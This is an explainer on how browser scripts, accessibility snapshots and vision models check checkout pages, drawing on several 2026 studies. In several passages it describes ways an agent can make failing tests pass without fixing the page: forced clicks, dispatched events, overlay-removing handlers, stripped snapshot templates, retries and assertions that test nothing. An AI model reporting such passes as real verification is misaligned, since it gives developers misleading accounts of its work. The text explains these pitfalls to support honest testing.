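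## What browser scripts and accessibility snapshots check

A browser script can take the checkout page through several states and check a condition after each one. For example, it can fill the basket, apply the discount, reload the page and compare the totals. Checking the same steps with screenshots would require several images and someone to read them. How much a passing script proves depends on how it presses the buttons and what it checks afterwards.

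### What happens on a scripted click

A Playwright script finds things on the page through locators, which are descriptions such as "the button named Apply". Playwright's *Actions* and its companion pages describe what happens when the script calls `click()` on one:

1. Playwright finds the element. If the description matches two buttons, the click fails with an error.
2. It waits until the element is visible, has stopped moving and is enabled.
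3. It scrolls the element into view if necessary.
4. It picks a point on the element, normally the centre, and checks that a click there would reach the element and not something on top of it.
5. It moves the mouse to that point and clicks.

Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines these conditions narrowly. An element has stopped moving if its position and size stay the same for two consecutive animation frames. It is enabled unless it is a button or form field with the `disabled` property, so a greyed-out link still counts as enabled.

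If a check fails, Playwright keeps trying. The default limit in Playwright's *Locator* is 30 seconds, after which the command fails with a timeout error. Retrying makes scripts more reliable, but it also lets them pass despite long delays. If a loading overlay covers the Apply button for 20 seconds, the script waits, clicks and passes, although many shoppers would have left by then. A limit under 20 seconds would make the script fail.

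Other commands check less. `fill()`, which puts text into a field, requires the field to be visible, enabled and editable, but doesn't check whether anything covers it. If the bar on the checkout page also covered the discount field, a script could still fill it in.

The click itself tests only one point. If the bar covered just the bottom 20 pixels of the 60-pixel Apply button, the centre would be clear and the click would succeed. To catch a partial overlap, the script can scroll to the end of the page and compare positions:

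```js
const button = await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Apply' }).boundingBox();
const bar = await page.locator('.pay-bar').boundingBox();
expect(button.y + button.height).toBeLessThanOrEqual(bar.y);
```

On the phone, the button ends at 844 pixels and the bar starts at 764, so the assertion correctly fails. The same comparison was useless in jsdom, where both positions were 0.

### What counts as visible

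Playwright treats an element as visible if it has a non-empty bounding box (the rectangle that encloses it) and doesn't have the style `visibility: hidden`. An element with `display: none` or zero size therefore isn't visible, but a completely transparent one (`opacity: 0`) is. The definition also doesn't depend on whether something covers the element, what colour its text is, or whether the user has scrolled to it.

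The assertion `toBeVisible()` therefore passes for the Apply button even while the bar covers it. It would also pass for white text on a white background. An agent can correctly report that "a browser test confirmed the button is visible" by Playwright's definition, even though the shopper can't see the button.

A click is a better test because it also checks whether another element covers the target. If the script shouldn't click, for instance because the button places an order, Playwright's `trial` option runs all the checks and skips the click.

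### Forced clicks and calls to page code

When a script times out because a button is covered, the agent can fix the page or change the script so that the click no longer fails. Playwright has two easy ways to make the click succeed without fixing the page. The `force` option skips the check that the element would receive the click. `dispatchEvent('click')` sends a click event straight to the element without using the mouse, which is equivalent to calling the button's `click()` function in the page.

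On the phone, with the bar over the Apply button, the choice of command determines the result:

| Command | What happens | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `click()` | Playwright waits, then reports a timeout | 50 |
| `click({ force: true })` | The click lands on the bar | 50 |
| `dispatchEvent('click')` | The Apply button's code runs | 45 |

The forced click reports success even though it never reached the button, so the script would pass unless it later checked the total. If the bar has a "Pay now" button where the click lands, the script presses that instead. The dispatched event is worse evidence because the total does fall to 45, so even a careful assertion passes.

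Both commands have legitimate uses. On some pages, moving the mouse over an element brings up another that is meant to receive the click. Playwright's documentation calls this behaviour "indistinguishable from a bug" and suggests forcing the click only if the developer knows the page does this. It suggests dispatching the event for people who are "not interested in testing your app under the real conditions". An agent that uses either command should explain why in its report, because the script no longer shows that a person could press the button.

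Playwright also lets a script register a handler that removes an overlay whenever it appears, so the test can continue. This is useful for a newsletter pop-up that appears at unpredictable times. But if an agent registered a handler for the payment bar, the button the bar covers would pass every check.

Calling page code can also cause the opposite error, a failure that real users wouldn't see. In *Why element.click() Isn't a Click*, כהן describes an agent that used programmatic clicks to tick two boxes in a form. The boxes appeared ticked both on screen and in the DOM, but the form rejected them and returned to its first step every time. Browsers mark programmatic clicks as not coming from a user, and כהן treats this mark as the sign that distinguishes them from real clicks.

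### A script for the checkout page

The script below runs in a phone-sized browser window. It first adds an item to the basket, because the shop redirects visitors with empty baskets away from the checkout.

```js
import { test, expect } from '@playwright/test';

test.use({ viewport: { width: 390, height: 844 } });

test('a shopper can apply SAVE10', async ({ page }) => {
  const total = page.locator('#total');
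  await page.goto('http://localhost:3000/products/lamp');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to basket' }).click();
  await expect(page.locator('#basket-count')).toHaveText('1');   // 1
  await page.goto('http://localhost:3000/checkout');
  await expect(total).toHaveText('50.00');                       // 2
  await page.getByLabel('Discount code').fill('SAVE10');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Apply' }).click();     // 3
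  await expect(total).toHaveText('45.00');                       // 4
});
```

Line 1 waits until the basket contains the item. Line 2 checks that the script has reached the checkout and that the page shows the full price, so a later total of 45 must mean the price changed. Line 3 fails. Playwright scrolls to the end of the page, finds that the bar covers the centre of the button, retries until it times out, and reports an error. The same script passes in a desktop-sized window.

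To test whether the discount lasts, the agent adds two lines at the end:

```js
  await page.reload();
  await expect(total).toHaveText('45.00');                       // 5
```

The phone result is unchanged because the script still stops at line 3, before the reload. On the desktop, the script now fails at line 5, where the total is 50 again. An agent that tested only the phone would have to repair the bar before it could discover the lost discount, so it is worth running the script at both sizes from the start.

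After both repairs the script passes, which is fairly strong evidence that someone with a screen of either size can press the button, and that the total changes from 50 to 45 and stays there after a reload in the same browser. The script doesn't show that the discount appears on the shopper's other devices or on the final bill. To test those, it would have to sign in from a second browser profile and complete an order. It also doesn't show that shoppers will find the field, because Playwright goes straight to it.

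### Scripts without a useful assertion

If the agent leaves out lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, the script still opens the pages, types the code and presses the button, but a pass shows only that every command finished. The script would pass even if the Apply button did nothing or lowered the total to 4.50. By default, an uncaught JavaScript error on the page doesn't fail a Playwright test either.

An ordinary click fails if the button is missing, disabled or covered, so such a script would still let the agent discover the bar. But "the browser test passes" suggests to a reader that the script checked much more than this.

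Some assertions add almost no evidence because they pass whether or not the feature works. `await expect(total).toBeVisible()` is true before the click, after it and after the reload, with or without a discount. Playwright's assertions keep checking until their condition is met or the time runs out, so one that is already true passes at once, possibly before the click has had any effect. A simple way to test an assertion is to remove the action it is supposed to check. If the script still passes without the click on Apply, the assertion doesn't test the discount.

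### What an accessibility snapshot lists

Playwright prints each entry in an accessibility snapshot as a role, a name in quotation marks and any states in square brackets. The role and states come from the HTML element or from ARIA attributes, which developers add to markup for assistive technology. For example, a `<button>` element has the role "button" and usually takes its name from the text inside it. A text field normally takes its name from its label, and the snapshot also shows what somebody has typed into the field.

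Here is a slightly shortened snapshot of the checkout page on the phone, after the script has filled in the code and scrolled to the end:

```yaml
- main:
  - heading "Checkout" [level=1]
  - text: Total 50.00
  - textbox "Discount code": SAVE10
  - button "Apply"
- region "Payment":
  - button "Pay now"
```

The Apply button is in the list even though the bar covers it. The accessibility tree comes from the DOM, so an element stays in it even when the browser paints something over it. Somebody using a screen reader could probably still press the button, so the entry isn't exactly wrong, but an agent that reads only this text has no reason to suspect a fault.

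Many agents read only text. Playwright MCP, Playwright's server for AI agents, uses accessibility snapshots instead of screenshots. It gives each entry in a snapshot a short reference, such as `e10`, which the agent uses to identify what to click. A snapshot takes fewer tokens than an image, works with models that can't process images, and means the agent doesn't have to guess coordinates. These are good reasons to use snapshots for operating a page, but a snapshot doesn't show what the page looks like.

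With an extra option, the snapshot includes the position and size of each entry:

```yaml
  - button "Apply" [box=16,784,358,60]
- region "Payment" [box=0,764,390,80]
```

The four numbers are the distance from the left, the distance from the top, the width and the height. The button runs from 784 to 844 pixels and the bar from 764 to 844, so they overlap. The agent will notice the overlap only if it compares the two entries, and it needs a click or a screenshot to tell which one is in front.

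### What snapshots omit and what they show well

A snapshot doesn't show whether elements overlap. It also leaves out colours, so an error message in pale grey on white appears the same as one in black. It gives the full text of a label even if the box around it cuts off the second half, and it lists an image by its text description whether or not the image has loaded. A chart or game drawn on a canvas, an area that scripts paint directly, may appear as one empty entry. Playwright therefore recommends adding screenshots for canvas applications, charts and pages with many images.

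The names can also be misleading, because they come from the page's code. If an agent gives a button the hidden label "Apply" but its visible text is "Remove", the snapshot lists a button named "Apply".

The snapshot is better than a screenshot for finding other faults. A model looking at a screenshot may confuse 45.00 with 46.00, but the snapshot contains the exact characters. A disabled button has `[disabled]` next to its name in the snapshot, while a screenshot shows only a slightly paler shade. The snapshot also labels ticked boxes, expanded menus and fields marked as invalid.

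Snapshots also reveal missing labels. If the words "Discount code" appear beside the field but the markup doesn't connect them to it, the page looks fine, but the snapshot shows a `textbox` with no name. A screen reader may announce the field without saying what it is for.

Accessibility snapshots are also easy to compare. Playwright suggests saving one before a click and one after it, then running an ordinary text comparison. Snapshots taken before and after the checkout page reloads would show the total changing from 45.00 to 50.00 and the code field becoming empty. Someone looking at two screenshots would have to spot both changes by eye.

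A test can store a snapshot as a template and compare later pages with it, but the comparison checks only what the template includes. The line `- button` matches a button with any name. A template that omits `[disabled]` matches the button whether or not it is disabled, and by default the page may contain items the template leaves out. An agent can therefore make a failing comparison pass by deleting details from the template, and the test will still appear to check the whole form.

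### Agents that derive checks from a requirement

The checkout script works because its author knew which totals to expect. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that works out such expectations from a written requirement. The agent divides the requirement into steps, each with a starting condition, an action and an expected result, then turns the conditions and results into assertions in a small Python-based language.

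The agent also keeps a history of the pages it has visited, so its assertions can refer to earlier pages. If the requirement is that a product is in the cart after a click, WebTestPilot can also check that the earlier items are still there and that the subtotal has risen by exactly the price of the new product. Two other agents in the study, LaVague and NaviQAte, make no assertions and count a test as passed once they reach its last step.

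Teoh and colleagues tested WebTestPilot on four open-source applications, including the shop system PrestaShop. They wrote 100 requirements from the applications' user guides and planted one bug for each. The bugs were missing controls, wrong data, actions that did nothing and links that led to the wrong place. Using GPT-4.1, WebTestPilot caught 96% of the bugs, and 96% of the failures it reported were real. PinATA, the only other agent in the study that makes assertions, caught 69% of the bugs, and only 26% of the failures it reported were real.

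PinATA was a weak competitor, however. In a separate test of whether the agents could follow instructions, it completed 8% of the test flows, while WebTestPilot completed 99%. An agent that fails to reach the cart will probably report a fault there, so many of PinATA's false alarms may reflect poor navigation more than poor judgement. The researchers also reproduced 23 real bugs from GitHub reports. WebTestPilot detected 22 of them and PinATA detected 15, a gap about as wide as on the planted bugs.

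The planted bugs also favoured this kind of agent, because each lay on the path its requirement described. The researchers left out crashes and purely cosmetic faults, such as bad positioning that doesn't affect how the page works. The lost discount resembles the planted data errors, so WebTestPilot might well catch it if the requirement mentioned a reload. The results don't show that it would notice a cramped or misaligned form.

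When the researchers deleted a tenth of the sentences from the requirement, the share of test flows that WebTestPilot completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. Summarising the requirement or rewriting it in another style had the same effect. Real requests to coding agents are often a single line, such as "add a discount field", which gives an agent very little to check.

### Testing without a checklist

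*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Models received a running application and a document describing its features, but no list of things to test. They wrote their own Playwright scripts, received a screenshot after each turn, and had up to 250 turns to explore the application and report its bugs.

The benchmark contains 102 applications, including shops, games and data tools, which Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 generated in a single pass. People tried out each application, several models searched it for further bugs, and the annotators confirmed each bug by hand and in the code. They confirmed 190 bugs, none of them planted by the researchers, in 79 of the applications and found none in the other 23.

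For each application with bugs, the recall score is the percentage of the bugs that the model found, and the precision score is the percentage of the model's reports that matched a known bug. On the 23 applications without bugs, a model gets 100 if it reports nothing and 0 otherwise. The final scores are averages over all the applications.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best recall score, 42.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best precision, 48.6. GPT-5.5 scored 39.4 for recall, more than double GPT-5.4's 17.6, so newer models may do considerably better. Some of the leading models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had helped compile the list of bugs, which probably favoured them.

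The models also had to pass or fail each application as a whole. Opus 4.7's published rates imply that it failed 74 of the 79 applications with bugs, but also 12 of the 23 without any. Its verdict was right for 83% of applications, compared with 77% if it had failed every one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed nearly all the faulty applications, but its recall score was only 37.7, so it often rejected an application without finding the bugs that made it faulty.

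Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their list must be missing some bugs, so an unmatched report may be correct and still lose the model points. But some reports were plainly wrong. On a gardening shop with no known bugs, Opus 4.7 reported a bug because the cart still showed seven items on the order confirmation page. The document didn't require the cart to be empty at that point, and one more click emptied it. The model observed this but kept the report.

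Hong and colleagues also had Opus 4.7 test the same applications in two other ways, using only a mouse and keyboard, or only reading the code:

| How Opus 4.7 tested | Recall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright scripts | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Reading the code | 35.9 | 10.6 |

Reading the code uncovered more bugs than using the mouse, but it also led the model to report many faults that never appeared when the application ran. Running the application mainly helped the model discard these false reports. Scripts were also cheaper than the mouse and keyboard, costing $181 for the whole benchmark instead of $311, because one script can carry out many actions in a single turn. Without the project document, the model's recall score with scripts dropped to 27.2.

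Browser scripts can miss bugs that appear only during certain mouse drags. Opus 4.7 ran 32 scripts on a diagram editor with four known bugs but found only one of the bugs. The scripts made only four real mouse drags, all inside the drawing area. One bug appeared only if the user released the mouse outside that area, and another only if the user dragged with a snapping feature turned on.

Some models went further and changed the page's code. To test a space-shooter game whose boss appears after two minutes of play, GPT-5.5 downloaded the page, added a function that could read and alter the game's private data, and moved the clock forward to just before the boss appears. It found real bugs this way, including bullets that stayed on screen after the boss's defeat, which it might never have reached by playing. But like a dispatched click, a script that sets the game's data directly can create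 situations no player could reach, and it doesn't test whether a player could get to the boss.

WebTestPilot's 96% and Opus 4.7's 43 aren't directly comparable, because the applications, bugs and scoring all differ. Still, WebTestPilot did far better with a much older model, most obviously because it had written steps with expected results. A coding agent is in a similar position when it checks the feature it was asked for, but when it looks for anything else its change may have broken, it is closer to the models that had to explore without a checklist.

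### Intermittent failures

A browser test is intermittent, or flaky, if it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. One cause is a race, where the result depends on whether the script or the network is faster. Without line 1 of the checkout script, for example, the script could open the checkout before the server had stored the item, and the shop would redirect it to the basket page. On a fast machine this might happen once in 50 runs.

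In a similar case, a script presses "Apply filters" and then clicks an item in the list while the page is still fetching the new list, so the click may land on an item that is about to disappear. *Supported click scenarios*, an early Playwright developer note, calls this "a typical flaky failure". Its solution is to wait for the server's response before the second click, which is safer than pausing for a fixed time because the response may take longer.

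Scripts can also read the page too early. The assertion `await expect(total).toHaveText('45.00')` repeats the check until the new total arrives. If the agent instead stores the text in a variable and compares that with 45.00, the script reads the page once and may get the old total. Playwright recommends the repeating form for text, attributes and the number of items to avoid this flakiness.

Animation is harder to handle. Playwright's two-frame wait lasts about a thirtieth of a second at 60 frames a second. If a menu slides halfway, pauses briefly and then continues, Playwright can treat it as stationary and click the wrong item. The developer note lists this as a case Playwright doesn't detect, and adds that a real user would probably just click again.

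A model's answers can also vary when it decides whether a page is correct. Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same screenshot of a shopping cart, asked each model ten times whether the cart contained only one item, and got seven different answers. Small error rates also add up over a long test. If a model judges each step correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it has only a 67% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. An assertion in code returns the same result whenever the page is the same, which is a good reason to have the model write the assertion once instead of judging the page on every run.

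Agents often rerun a test that fails intermittently. That is reasonable if the fault is in the script, but the fault may be in the page. Suppose the shop's server loses the discount on three out of ten attempts. If the test setup allows two retries and accepts any pass, the test fails only when all three runs fail, which happens 2.7% of the time. The agent would nearly always report a pass, even though 30% of shoppers would lose their discount.

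Running the test several times and reporting the count, such as nine passes out of ten, is more informative. But a fault that affects one run in ten still has about a 35% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

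## What models miss and wrongly flag in screenshots

A browser script mostly checks what its author thought of, so a coding agent may also inspect a screenshot for anything else that looks wrong. To measure how often models get this right, researchers need screenshots whose faults they already know.

### Planting a fault in the page's code

Researchers can make screenshots with a known fault by changing one thing in a good page's code. On a checkout page, for example, a program could give the Apply button square corners and leave the other buttons' corners rounded. The browser renders the page again and returns the button's position and size, so the researchers know exactly where the fault is. The model gets only the screenshot. The researchers also show it unchanged pages, where any fault it reports is a false alarm.

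Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenProof*, used this method to test how well models find faults on phone screens. Most of the team works for OPPO, a phone maker. Their main test has 2,765 screenshots, and 607 of them are clean (120 real screenshots and 487 pictures of AI-generated pages). Each of the other 2,158 has one planted fault:

- 920 have a general fault, which would be wrong in any design. Examples are overlapping elements, a missing image or text that runs off the screen.
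- 1,238 have a local style fault, which makes one element unlike the rest of its page. It may have a different colour or icon, or come from another phone maker's design system.

The models received no original design and no description of the page. They had to decide whether the screen was faulty and draw a box around each fault.

Sun and colleagues count a model's box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. This ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the faulty button is 200 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the model draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too low. The boxes share 7,000 square pixels and together cover 13,000, so the ratio is 0.54 and the finding counts as correct. If the box is 20 pixels too low, the ratio is 0.43, and the button counts as both a missed fault and a false finding.

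This rule is strict for small elements, but it explains only a little of the results below. When Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.37 to 0.43, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

### False alarms on clean pages

| Model | Clean real pages flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
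|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Sun and colleagues tested five frontier models, which flagged between 18% and 62% of the clean real pages and between 18% and 82% of the clean generated ones. Argon had the fewest false alarms. Even at a rate of 18%, an agent that checks four correct screenshots has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the model's errors are independent. Claude Opus 5.5, running at medium effort, found the most faults of the frontier models, but it also reported faults on most of the clean pages, so its reports are weak evidence that a page is faulty.

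The researchers built ProofJudge by training a small open model with 9 billion parameters on 17,285 examples, 42% of them clean. The same program planted the faults in the training and test pages, which favours ProofJudge over the general models, although the two sets used different page designs. ProofJudge costs roughly $0.04 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $4.42 for Argon.

ProofJudge has few false alarms, largely because the researchers keep a finding only when the model gives a very low probability that the page is clean. This cut-off removed most of the false alarms without lowering the F1 score. Without it, ProofJudge flagged 25% of the clean real pages and 58% of the clean generated ones, and its F1 score was 0.46.

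Sun and colleagues also tried ProofJudge as a filter, sending gpt-6.1-sol only the 42% of pages that ProofJudge had flagged. False alarms fell from 38% to 1% of the clean real pages and from 36% to 4% of the clean generated ones, but the pair found only 28% of the faults, compared with 37% for gpt-6.1-sol alone. Combining ProofJudge's findings with Argon's caught 55% of the faults, more than either model alone, but also flagged 20% of the clean real pages and 24% of the clean generated ones.

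### Broken words and touching letters

For a separate test of text layout, Sun and colleagues planted 367 faults by changing letter spacing, line height or line breaks. They added 75 clean pages and 71 pages on which every comparable label or paragraph had the same unusual spacing. They counted those 71 pages as fault-free because the spacing was consistent.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
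|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text-layout faults found | 47% | 54% | 72% | 43% |
| Words broken in the middle | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Last word or letter alone on a line | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Letters that touch | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| Clean pages flagged | 32% | 49% | 80% | 15% |
| Consistently spaced pages flagged | 56% | 68% | 96% | 13% |

Results vary widely around the averages. An agent could rely on any of these models to notice a broken word, but only Opus found most of the touching letters, and it also flagged four out of five clean pages. The last row is harder to interpret because a designer might reasonably object to very wide spacing even when it is consistent across the page.

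Models also do poorly on pages with natural faults. *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on Chinese-language interfaces. Design experts had annotated its 4,759 pages for six kinds of display fault. According to Sun and colleagues, nine models averaged an F1 of 0.22 on text that overflowed its box and 0.11 on text that differed from one screen to the next.

### Wrong labels and missing interaction

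An apparent false alarm may also be a real fault that the researchers overlooked. One of the *ScreenProof* researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found wrong labels on 85 (18%). Some supposedly clean pages had a fault, and some planted changes were invisible or looked fine. Leaving out the 85 items changed each model's F1 by at most 0.01 and didn't affect the ranking, so Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the false alarms were the models' mistakes.

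That check offers limited reassurance because removing 85 items from a test of this size can't change the scores much, and nobody checked the other items by hand. If their labels are wrong equally often, the true rates could differ noticeably from the published ones.

A second check supports the conclusion better. Three AI judges looked for faults on 75 supposedly clean generated pages, and on 13 of them at least two judges marked the same place, such as a send button cut off at the screen's edge. After the researchers removed those 13 pages, Argon still flagged 16% of the rest, down from 20%, and gpt-6.1-sol flagged 39%, down from 41%. Argon was one of the three judges, so the check wasn't fully independent.

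The test covers single phone screens, with no scrolling, clicking or motion. It therefore leaves out faults like the two on the checkout page, which appear only when someone scrolls or reloads.

### What a flag means when faults are rare

Sun and colleagues also tested the models on 600 screenshots from OwlEye, an older collection of screens from real Android apps. Half of the screenshots have display faults, such as missing images, overlapping text or the word "null" in place of a value. The models had to judge whether each screen was faulty but did not have to locate the fault correctly.

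Argon did best, with an accuracy of 84% on 600 screens. It caught 96% of the 300 faulty screens but also wrongly flagged 28% of the 300 normal ones.

It is unlikely that half of a developer's pages are faulty. In *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs*, Mao, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected screenshots from more than 1,200 popular apps and web pages, and normal screens heavily outnumbered defective ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are faulty and Argon performs as it did on OwlEye. It would flag 96 of the faulty pages and 252 (28%) of the 900 clean ones, so only 96 of its 348 flags (28%) would be right.

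The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of pages with a fault, d is the share of faulty pages that the model flags, and f is the share of clean pages that it flags. When p is 0.5, as in OwlEye, 77% of Argon's flags are right, but when p is 0.01, only about 3% are. The share falls even though d and f stay the same, because there are far more clean pages for each faulty one.

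The other models have more false alarms or miss more faults. For 1,000 pages with 100 faulty ones, their OwlEye results imply:

| Model | Faulty pages flagged | Faulty pages missed | Clean pages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96 | 4 | 252 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 1 | 477 | 17% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 100 | 0 | 567 | 15% |
| ProofJudge | 71 | 29 | 225 | 24% |

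By these figures, only four of the 652 pages Argon doesn't flag are faulty, or 0.6%, compared with 10% of all the pages. A developer could look at the 348 flagged pages and skip the rest.

That reassurance holds only for faults like those in OwlEye, which are mostly conspicuous. In *ScreenProof*'s main test, Argon correctly located just 40% of the faults. If it flagged only 40 of the 100 faulty pages, it would pass the other 60. At the test's 18% false-alarm rate, it would also pass 738 of the 900 clean pages, so 7.5% of the passed pages would be faulty, hardly better than the original 10%. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model can flag a faulty page while pointing to the wrong element. But a developer usually doesn't know in advance which kind of fault a page has, so can't assume the 96% applies.

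The two tests do rank models similarly on false alarms. Sun and colleagues compared 21 models and variants, and those that flagged many clean real pages in *ScreenProof* also flagged many normal OwlEye screens, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation between the F1 scores was only 0.58. ProofJudge had the best F1 on its own kind of test but came behind Argon, Opus and gpt-6.1-sol on OwlEye.

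### When a model acts on the findings

An agent that inspects a screenshot usually then edits the page, so a false alarm can lead it to damage something that worked. Sun and colleagues tested this on 40 clean pages and 85 pages with one style fault each. In each faulty page, the rest of the page showed the correct value. For example, one button's corners might differ from those of the other buttons.

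gpt-6.1-sol acted as the fixer. It received each page's code, a screenshot and sometimes a hint. With no hint, its instructions were to fix whatever didn't match the rest of the page or return the page unchanged. With another model's findings, it had to fix the reported problems that were real and change nothing else. A repair counted if it removed at least three quarters of the pixel differences from the original within the faulty area. The researchers counted a clean page as harmed if more than 1% of its pixels changed.

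| What the fixer received | Faults repaired | Clean pages harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault | 95% | 0% |
| Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |

The fixer did much better without Argon's findings than with them. When Argon identified the wrong element, the fixer left the real fault alone because it had been instructed to change nothing else. ProofJudge missed many of the subtle faults, so the fixer received no reports of them to act on.

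In another condition, Argon decided only whether a page needed fixing, and the fixer received no other hint. The fixer repaired 72% of the faults, compared with 55% when it had Argon's findings, and harmed 10% of the clean pages. Argon must therefore have flagged at least 72% of the faulty pages, but its findings were less useful to the fixer than the flag alone.

This test suits coding agents because they normally have the page's code. A rule that applies to only one of several buttons may be easier to notice in a stylesheet than in a picture, which may also make the planted faults too easy to find. The researchers discarded their first run because the inserted code gave the faults away, and they say the rewritten version may still stand out. They ran each condition once, and 12% of 40 clean pages is only about five pages, so the small differences in harm mean little.

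### Scoring one picture or comparing two

An agent can ask a model to rate a screenshot, or show it two versions and ask which is better. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with more than 4,000 planted errors. They tested models on written answers about images and on pictures made by image generators, but not on finding faults in user interfaces. The four models they tested as judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen model.

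An error counted as missed if it left the judge's score unchanged. With the simplest instructions, the judges missed 32 to 44% of the errors in written answers and 46 to 55% of those in pictures. When they compared the faulty version with the original, they did not prefer the original for 13 to 23% of the written answers and 32 to 36% of the pictures.

Comparing two versions can also lead judges to penalise harmless changes. The researchers made some changes of this kind, such as rewording an answer without altering its meaning. In the simplest set-up, the judges preferred the original written answer more than 80% of the time, although both versions were equally good. An agent that compares screenshots from before and after an intended change can expect a similar problem, as it would with baseline images.

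The scores for single answers were also less informative than the miss rates suggest, because they changed for 56 to 68% of the written answers with real errors but also for 50 to 57% of those with harmless edits. A small drop in a model's rating of a page is therefore weak evidence that the page got worse.

The judges usually missed fewer errors when asked to rate specific qualities separately. Khan and colleagues also found that judges sometimes described an error in their explanation but didn't lower the score. This accounts for only a small part of the missed errors, because reading the explanations recovered only a few more.

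### Finding faults while using an app

A coding agent that operates an app has to find the right screen before it can notice a fault there. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately, using 508 defects from public bug reports reproduced in 61 real Android apps. Roughly half were display defects, such as garbled text. The others appeared when someone used the app, such as a search button that did nothing.

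The agents received tasks that led towards the relevant part of the app without mentioning the defect:

| System | Defects exposed | Defects reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 55% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 88% | 57% |

For layout defects, Claude Code reached the right screen 97% of the time but reported the fault in only 54% of cases. In one app, the icons beside two entries in a settings list were clearly larger than the others. A screenshot can capture a fault like this, but the agent still has to recognise it.

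A model produced these scores, which adds some uncertainty. Chen and colleagues compared its judgements with labels from two people experienced in testing Android apps. The model recognised 97% of the correct defect reports, with an F1 of 0.94.

In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5.5 on its own raised a false alarm by mistaking a page that was still loading for a display defect. The same model in Claude Code waited, looked again and saw the content appear. In another run, the model on its own clicked the wrong post and reported a navigation fault, while in Claude Code it retried the click and found that the navigation worked. Agents also made the opposite mistake, blaming themselves for real defects in the app. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

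### Possible causes and the evidence for them

**Image size.** Many services shrink large images before a vision model processes them. If a service limits the longer side to 1,600 pixels, a full-page capture of 1,280 by 3,600 pixels shrinks to 569 pixels wide, and text 12 pixels tall shrinks to just over 5. Small print could easily become unreadable, so it makes sense to send the model a crop of the area that matters.

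Shrinking doesn't explain all the misses. The *ScreenProof* images were 720 by 1,600 pixels, and Sun and colleagues say that resizing lost nothing, apparently referring to ProofJudge. ProofJudge still found only 5% of the labels whose letters touched. An earlier version, trained on images about 7% smaller on each side, found 4% of the altered corners. Its successor, which used full-size images, found 50%, but the researchers had also changed its training examples and rewards. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues varied image size alone, so these experiments can't show how much size matters.

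**Models can miss small differences.** The experimental evidence is stronger here because Sun and colleagues planted some faults at several strengths. Across all strengths, Argon found 41% of the labels with wider letter spacing than their neighbours, and gpt-6.1-sol found 59%. At the weakest strength, which adds about one pixel between letters in 16-pixel text, Argon found 0% and gpt-6.1-sol found 8%.

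The number of changed pixels poorly predicts how hard a fault is to find. A typical colour fault changed only 2.6% of the pixels in the element's box, yet Argon found half of these faults, compared with 38% of general faults such as overlaps and missing images.

**Missing knowledge.** Frontier models found only 5 to 19% of the icons that came from another design system. Three AI judges examined 62 of these faults and decided that 43 looked normal on their page, so only someone who knew the phone maker's conventions could recognize them as wrong. Argon and gpt-6.1-sol found none of the 43, and Opus found three. A description of the intended design might help models find such faults, but better image perception wouldn't.

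Models seem to recognise a fault more easily when they don't have to search the page for it. Sun and colleagues drew a red box around a fault and asked models to name it from a list. Argon answered 59 of 70 questions correctly, but it located only 40% of the faults on unmarked pages. The two tasks used different questions and scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly. Their scoring model first picked out the relevant screens from each recorded agent run, then judged those. Without the first step, the share of correct reports it recognised fell from 97% to 77%. The test used long sequences of screens, but the result supports giving a model only the screenshots it needs.

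Sun and colleagues ran gpt-6.1-sol at five levels of reasoning effort and Argon at three, on 138 pages. No level clearly beat the usual one, and the higher levels took two to five times as long. Khan and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, which generally made side-by-side comparisons worse.

**Expectation.** A model may report what a page normally contains instead of what this one shows. There is some evidence that this causes false alarms. Argon flagged 56% of the pages with consistently unusual spacing and 32% of the ordinary clean pages, so it seems to have compared the spacing with a general idea of how pages look. There is much less evidence that expectation makes models overlook faults. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5.5 started installing a game and assumed the installation had succeeded without checking, but a single run can't show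 whether the cause was expectation or carelessness.

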